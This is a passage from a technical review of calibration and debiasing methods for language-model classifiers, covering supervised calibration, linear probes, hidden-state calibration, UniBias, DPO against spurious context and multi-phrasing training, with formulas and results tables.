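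Knowing where to divide the input is harder. An entailment input splits naturally into a premise and a hypothesis, but a film review has no such division. A user could query the model with "Spielberg" alone, but only if they already suspected that the name was biasing the prediction. Removing half the review at random could remove the evidence along with the biasing cue.

Wu, Huang and Wu (2025), in *Beyond Spurious Signals*, try to make this cut automatically for posts that combine an image and text. In a sarcasm dataset, the word "weather" and pictures of ceramic mugs often came with the label "sarcastic". Their method uses a model to mask the parts of the text that carry its main meaning, and alters the most important regions of the image. It then queries the model on what is left of each and subtracts the results:

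corrected P = P(full post) − α × P(image context) − β × P(text context)

This should remove less real evidence than discounting a whole half, if the model separates meaning from context correctly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it can make mistakes. The correction also takes three times as much computation as a single query. They choose α and β by testing values on labelled data.

A version that retrains the model leaves an example uncorrected if both leftover contexts raise the probability of its correct label by more than 0.1. This addresses the risk of removing real evidence, but the check works only on examples whose correct label is known.

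## Corrections learned from labels, hidden states or retraining

Task calibration gets extra information from extra queries. Labelled examples are another source, and a correction learned from them can reverse a model's ranking where it is mostly backwards, which no estimate of the prior can do. But a learned correction that uses only the label scores still can't distinguish a score raised by a cue from one raised by evidence. Corrections that use the model's hidden states or retrain the model are more likely to separate the two.

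### A slope and an intercept for each class

Gundem and colleagues propose supervised calibration, which replaces the single constant per label with a straight line:

corrected log-odds of class c = w × (model's log-odds of class c) + b

The log-odds compare class c with one fixed reference class, and each class has its own w and b. The intercept b reweights the class. The slope w scales the log-odds, and a negative slope reverses their sign. Fixing w at 1 reduces the method to ordinary reweighting.

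Finding w and b is a logistic regression, which requires scores for texts whose labels are known. The prompt's own examples supply them:

1. Choose some of the prompt's examples, in some order, to form a shorter prompt.
2. Run each remaining example through the shorter prompt, and record its log-odds with its true label.
3. Repeat this for other choices and orders, then fit w and b to all the results.
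4. Do the same for several prompt lengths. To classify a new text, run it through several short prompts of each length and average the corrected probabilities.

Four examples give 12 ordered pairs to use as short prompts, and each pair leaves two examples over. That makes 24 data points, but they come from only four texts, so the regression can easily fit chance patterns. Gundem and colleagues add two regularisers, restrictions that keep the regression from following its data too closely.

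The context-invariance penalty applies when the same text has run through two different short prompts. It grows as the two sets of corrected probabilities, P and Q, move apart:

penalty = −Σ (P log Q + Q log P)

This sum isn't zero when P and Q agree, unless both are also certain. The penalty therefore rewards confidence as well as consistency.

The directional trust region limits how far the line can depart from w = 1 and b = 0, which would leave the scores alone. For two classes the condition is

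w / √(w² + b²) ≥ cos α

The angle α depends on the model's uncorrected accuracy on held-out examples. It is 20° if accuracy is at least 90%, 45° from 70% to 90%, and 90° from 50% to 70%. Below 50% there is no limit, and only then can the slope turn negative. With a positive slope, the threshold on the model's log-odds is −b/w, so an angle of 20° keeps it within 0.36 of zero. That would be too little to remove the 0.48 offset GPT-3 showed on "N/A".

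### What the slope adds

Gundem and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets with the same three seven-billion-parameter models as before. These are average macro-F1 scores without a correction, with batch calibration and with supervised calibration:

| Model | 4 examples | 8 examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 53.5 / 67.7 / 68.7 | 47.0 / 60.9 / 69.6 | 49.8 / 62.1 / 68.5 |
| Llama-2 | 67.6 / 68.7 / 71.3 | 60.8 / 60.5 / 68.7 | 60.7 / 60.7 / 68.0 |
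| Mistral | 72.2 / 68.6 / 72.8 | 61.9 / 60.2 / 72.8 | 61.5 / 61.2 / 74.6 |

(The four-example tests leave out SST-5 and TREC, which have more classes than that.)

Supervised calibration leads batch calibration by 7.1 points on average. With four examples, the average lead is only 2.6 points, and batch calibration is more accurate for Qwen2 and Llama-2. On TweetEval-hate, supervised calibration with four examples lowered Mistral's score from 54.5 to 37.4, while with sixteen it raised the score from 43.4 to 72.3.

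The most striking gain is on SST-5, which grades film reviews from "terrible" to "great". With eight examples, Qwen2's accuracy was 24% without a correction, no more than 25% with the older methods, and 44% with supervised calibration. Gundem and colleagues attribute the gain to the negative slopes. For "bad" against "terrible", the average slope was −0.19 and the average intercept −1.29, so "bad" beats "terrible" only if the model's original log-odds for "bad" over "terrible" are below −6.8. For this pair, the correction therefore mostly stops the classifier from answering "bad" and makes little use of the score it reverses.

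With the slope fixed at 1, supervised calibration reached 22% accuracy on SST-5. Its macro-F1 was 10.0, compared with 15.7 for no correction and 41.1 for the full method, so learning the slopes clearly helped. But intercepts of zero would have matched the uncorrected model, so the restricted version must have learned poor intercepts, and its score isn't the best that constants alone can achieve. For Llama-2 and Mistral, contextual calibration had higher accuracy on SST-5 (50% and 54%) than supervised calibration (46% and 49%), though its macro-F1 was 12 to 17 points lower.

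The regularisers also seem to matter. In an ablation, macro-F1 was 63.4 without a correction, 69.5 with the correction but neither regulariser, about 70.5 with either one alone and 74.6 with both. The standard errors for the corrected versions are four to six points, so their order could be partly due to chance.

Averaging over short prompts is slow. With eight examples, classifying 256 texts took about 11 seconds with the older methods. Averaging took 43 seconds with one short prompt of each length and 260 seconds with six, after about eight minutes of fitting. The main experiments used up to 24 short prompts of each length, which would take about 17 minutes at the same rate. Gundem and colleagues suggest using only the best single length when computation is limited.

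### The same scores get the same answer

With two classes, the slope and intercept still set only one threshold, though they can also reverse the order. A more flexible rule could use several thresholds. In the four-group example, the log-odds are −0.5 and 1.9 for the negative texts and 1.5 and 3.9 for the positive ones. A rule that switches its predicted class at 0.5, 1.7 and 2.9 classifies all four groups correctly without any information about which texts contain the cue.

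This works only because the invented scores are so tidy. If the cue adds 2.0 instead of 2.4, positive texts without it and negative texts with it both score 1.5. Any rule f that uses only the score s then has to treat them alike:

if s(x) = s(x′), then f(s(x)) = f(s(x′))

One of the two groups gets the wrong answer whatever f is, and more labelled data won't help. In the noisy version of the example, which is closer to real scores, no rule that uses only the score does better than a single well-placed threshold.

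More classes can help a little, because a cue may leave a recognisable pattern in the scores of several labels. But two texts with the same score for every label still get the same answer.

### More flexible rules for the same scores

Abbas, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing In-context Learning via Linear Probe Calibration*, learn a full matrix A and a vector b:

corrected probabilities = softmax(Ap + b)

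Linear probe calibration replaces contextual calibration's diagonal matrix with a full one, so the probability of "sports" can influence the corrected score of "business". It fits the matrix, which has 196 entries for DBPedia's 14 topics, by gradient descent on labelled texts outside the prompt. The correction uses only a text's label probabilities. With two labels whose probabilities sum to one, it is again equivalent to a single threshold, though it may swap which label is predicted on each side.

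Anyone with extra labelled texts could also just add them to the prompt. Abbas and colleagues compared the two uses of ten extra texts on GPT-2 XL, starting from a prompt with four examples:

| Ten extra labelled texts | Correction | SST-2 | TREC | Subj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | None | 66.3 | 24.0 | 52.8 |
| Not used | Contextual calibration | 78.9 | 41.3 | 67.8 |
| Added to the prompt | None | 68.9 | 35.9 | 69.3 |
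| Added to the prompt | Contextual calibration | 75.9 | 43.5 | 61.9 |
| Used to learn A and b | Linear probe calibration | 86.2 | 45.9 | 72.9 |

(Subj asks whether a sentence is objective or subjective.)

Using the labelled examples to learn the correction worked better each time, though on TREC and Subj it beat the next-best option by only two to four points. It also shortens the prompt, so every later query takes less compute. In other experiments, Abbas and colleagues chose among up to 300 labelled texts.

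Linear probe calibration can make the model's confidence more accurate, as well as its answers. On SST-2, GPT-J had an expected calibration error of 0.059. Contextual calibration raised it to 0.197, probably because its softmax step understates high probabilities. Linear probe calibration lowered it to 0.046, since a learned matrix can correct this understatement.

Lin, Wang and You (2025), in *Ensemble Debiasing Across Class and Sample Levels for Fairer Prompting Accuracy*, combine two kinds of correction. A class-level correction multiplies a class's probability by a fixed weight. A "sample-level" correction replaces the probability with the value of a triangular function, which is zero up to a, rises to 1 at b and falls back to zero at c. The triangular functions come from Lin and You (2024), *Let the Fuzzy Rule Speak*. In an example from that paper, Llama-2-13B classified a news story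 about unemployment claims, giving "World" a probability of 0.42 and "Business", the correct answer, 0.32. The triangle for "Business" runs from 0.125 to 0.375 with its peak at 0.25, and it raised the 0.32 to 0.47. The functions for the other three topics returned zero, so the corrected answer was "Business".

The same triangle would reduce a "Business" probability of 0.90 to zero. If every class ends up at zero, the method restores the original probabilities. A triangle can change the ranking of texts, much like the rule with three switching points. But the correction is "sample-level" only in that its size depends on the probability itself, so two stories with equal probabilities get equal corrections, even if a misleading word produced one of those probabilities.

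The combined method uses simulated annealing to pick one of 30 weights or 19 triangles for each class. This search tries random changes and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. The search optimizes for both overall accuracy and similar accuracy across classes. It needs a labelled set, which can be all or part of the task's training data.

With one example in the prompt, the combination raised Llama-2-13B's average accuracy over seven datasets from 59.4% to 72.2%. Weights alone reached 69.2% and triangles alone 67.2%. The average gap in accuracy between two classes fell from 40.5 points to about 15 with each of the three versions. But Lin and You had earlier reported 72.0% for triangles alone, with the same model and datasets. Most of the difference comes from DDI, a dataset of drug interactions, where triangles alone scored 69.3% in the earlier paper and 29.4% in the later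 one. The case for combining the two corrections therefore depends a lot on this dataset.

When Lin and colleagues dropped the balance term, accuracy on DDI rose from 52.9% to 82.2%, but the average accuracy gap between classes rose from 16.4 to 39.8 points. With five classes, a classifier that always gives the same answer has a gap of 40, so the corrections found by the search probably gave almost every text the most common label.

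### Classifying by hidden states

A language model computes its token probabilities from a hidden state, a list of typically thousands of numbers that summarises the prompt up to that point. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector of the same length, and the token's raw score is the product of the two. For two labels,

log-odds = h · (e_Positive − e_Negative)

where h is the hidden state and the e's are the vectors of the label words. This reduces the whole hidden state to its position along one direction. Two texts can have the same log-odds and very different hidden states, so the information that a cue was present may still be there after the label scores have lost it.

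Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning*, argue that label words often set a poor direction for separating the classes. They plotted the hidden states of OPT-2.7B for 2,048 prompts about restaurant reviews. The positive and negative reviews formed fairly distinct clusters, but a boundary based on the label words separated them badly. Shifting the boundary without changing its direction, as batch calibration does, didn't fix this.

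Their method, hidden calibration, leaves out the label words' vectors. It runs labelled texts through the prompt, averages the hidden states of each class to get a centre, and gives a new text the label of the nearest centre:

answer = the label whose centre is closest to h

With two classes, this is again a threshold on one number, but the labelled texts determine the direction along which it lies.

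Suppose the hidden state has two coordinates, evidence and cue, and the cue coordinate is 2.4 when the cue is present and 0 otherwise. If half the labelled texts of each class contain the cue, the centres are (1, 1.2) and (−1, 1.2). They differ only in evidence, so the cue doesn't affect the classification, and the classifier gets all four combinations of class and cue right. Now suppose every positive labelled text contains the cue and no negative one does. The centres become (1, 2.4) and (−1, 0), and the classifier misclassifies positive texts without the cue and negative texts with it. Hidden calibration can remove a cue's effect without anyone naming the cue, but it can also learn the cue from an unbalanced sample. In this example, the classifier still gets all four combinations right with a smaller imbalance, where three quarters of the positive labelled texts and one quarter of the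 negative ones contain the cue.

Cho and colleagues used 16 labelled texts per class on ten datasets and six models, from GPT-2 XL to the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2. Their method's macro-F1 was about 20% higher, in relative terms, than that of the strongest other method. On OPT-2.7B, it beat the other methods with one labelled text per class, and its score kept improving as more were added.

Some of the gain over contextual and batch calibration may come from having labels, which those methods can't use. In a fairer comparison, hidden states also did better than the probabilities of the whole vocabulary when both used the same nearest-centre rule and the same labelled texts. But the main results are averages over ordinary datasets, so they don't show how well the method works on texts with a misleading cue.

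Hidden calibration adds almost no computation per text, but it requires access to the hidden states, so it only works with models a user can run directly.

### Removing biased components

*UniBias* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) edits the model instead of its output. A language model's hidden state is the sum of contributions from many components, mainly attention heads and feedforward vectors. Feedforward layers process each position separately, and each adds fixed vectors in varying amounts. Multiplying one component's contribution by the label words' vectors shows how far that component pushes the answer towards each label.

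Several familiar biases in Llama-2 7B have been traced to its feedforward vectors and attention heads. Feedforward vectors favoured "positive" over "negative" before the model had any input, and the model leaned the same way on film reviews. One attention head gave most weight to the last example in the prompt, whichever order the examples came in. A different head in the same layer usually gave more weight to the example whose label matched the test text. Relying on that head alone would have classified 35 of 40 texts correctly.

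UniBias sets a model component to zero if, across a set of unlabelled texts, its contribution is related to the labels, favours some labels over others, and hardly varies from text to text. A grid search sets the cut-offs for these three conditions. Zhou and colleagues report better performance on 12 datasets and less sensitivity to the choice, order and format of the examples.

The third condition determines what kind of bias UniBias can find. A component that pushes towards Positive by about the same amount for every review contributes to the label offset. If a component pushes towards Positive only when a review mentions Spielberg, its effect varies a lot between reviews, so UniBias leaves it in place. UniBias therefore targets the label offset, as reweighting does, even though it works much deeper inside the model.

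### Training a model to ignore misleading context

Retraining can change how a model responds to the cue itself. Nam and Demszky (2026), in *Mitigating LLM biases toward spurious social contexts using direct preference optimization*, studied models that rate teaching from classroom transcripts. They added either a favourable or an unfavourable version of a sentence that should not affect the rating, such as a note about the teacher's qualifications. They measured bias as the average difference between the same transcript's ratings under the two versions.

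On a seven-point scale, favourable wording about formal education raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rating of instructional support by 1.48 points. GPT-5's rating was 2.82 points higher when the user stated a high rating of their own than when they stated a low one. Asking the same question twice without any added sentence changed the average rating by at most 0.05 points. The closed models agreed better with expert raters than the small open ones did, but the added sentences often changed the closed models' ratings more. Telling a model to consider only relevant information didn't reliably reduce the bias. Step-by-step reasoning didn't either, and it sometimes made the bias worse.

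Nam and Demszky then trained four small open models with a version of direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one response over another. The preferred response is the reasoning and rating the model gave without the added sentence, and the rejected one is what it wrote with the sentence in the prompt. The sentence stays in the prompt during training, so the model learns to respond as if it weren't there. A second part of the training uses the experts' ratings.

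These are the results for instructional support, where rank correlation measures agreement with the experts:

| Model | Bias: before → after | Rank correlation: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.30 → 0.05 | 0.19 → 0.22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.79 → 0.15 | 0.13 → 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.47 → 0.04 | 0.21 → 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 → 0.04 | 0.08 → 0.21 |

The bias fell by 84% on average. The reported 52% average improvement in rank correlation comes mostly from Llama 3.1 8B, whose correlation started near zero. Even after training, none of the models agrees closely with the experts.

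Both parts of the training seem necessary. Two other versions of DPO, which did not use the experts' ratings as a separate target, removed the bias in most cases, but often by making the model give every transcript the same rating. Training on the experts' ratings alone raised Llama 3.1 8B's rank correlation to 0.29 but also raised its bias from 0.23 to 1.20.

The models had seen only sentences about teaching experience in training. The benefit mostly carried over to formal education and certification, but not to users who stated their own rating. For Qwen2.5 7B, the effect of a stated rating grew from 3.22 to 3.83 points. So this method, too, requires knowing the cue, or at least a similar one, and being able to show the model the same input without it. It also needed expert-scored transcripts.

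### Training a model on many phrasings

In a thesis, Sadrieh tried to make a model's answers independent of how a prompt phrases the task. That would remove one reason label offsets change, although it doesn't target cues in the text being classified. Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets with about 417,000 examples, each in several phrasings, and tested them on 11 datasets from other tasks.

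Different phrasings of the same example can pull the model's weights in opposite directions. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two phrasings disagreed about the direction of change for 57% of the weights, and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the size of the update. Sadrieh's Prompt-TIES method reduces this conflict in three steps:

1. Compute a separate update for each phrasing and set the smallest 20% of its entries to zero.
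2. For each weight, choose the direction with the larger total across the phrasings.
3. Average only the updates that agree with that direction.

A variant, Prompt-DARE, drops entries at random in the first step. Both methods roughly halved the variation in a single example's score between phrasings on the two small models, which have about one billion parameters or fewer. The measure leaves out examples that the model got wrong under every phrasing, since these would look perfectly stable.

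The advantage disappeared on the two eight-billion-parameter models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA. The phrasings conflicted as much in these models as in the smaller ones, and Sadrieh suspects that LoRA's small added weights don't line up well enough to merge one by one. Mixing all the phrasings at random gave the best accuracy on three of the four models but barely improved stability. Each training run took six to ten hours, on one high-end GPU for the small models and four for the large ones.

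Consistent answers can also be wrong. Sadrieh examined six COPA questions on which Llama 3.2 1B, trained on randomly mixed phrasings, had been especially inconsistent. After training with Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer under every phrasing for four of them, but one of those answers was wrong.
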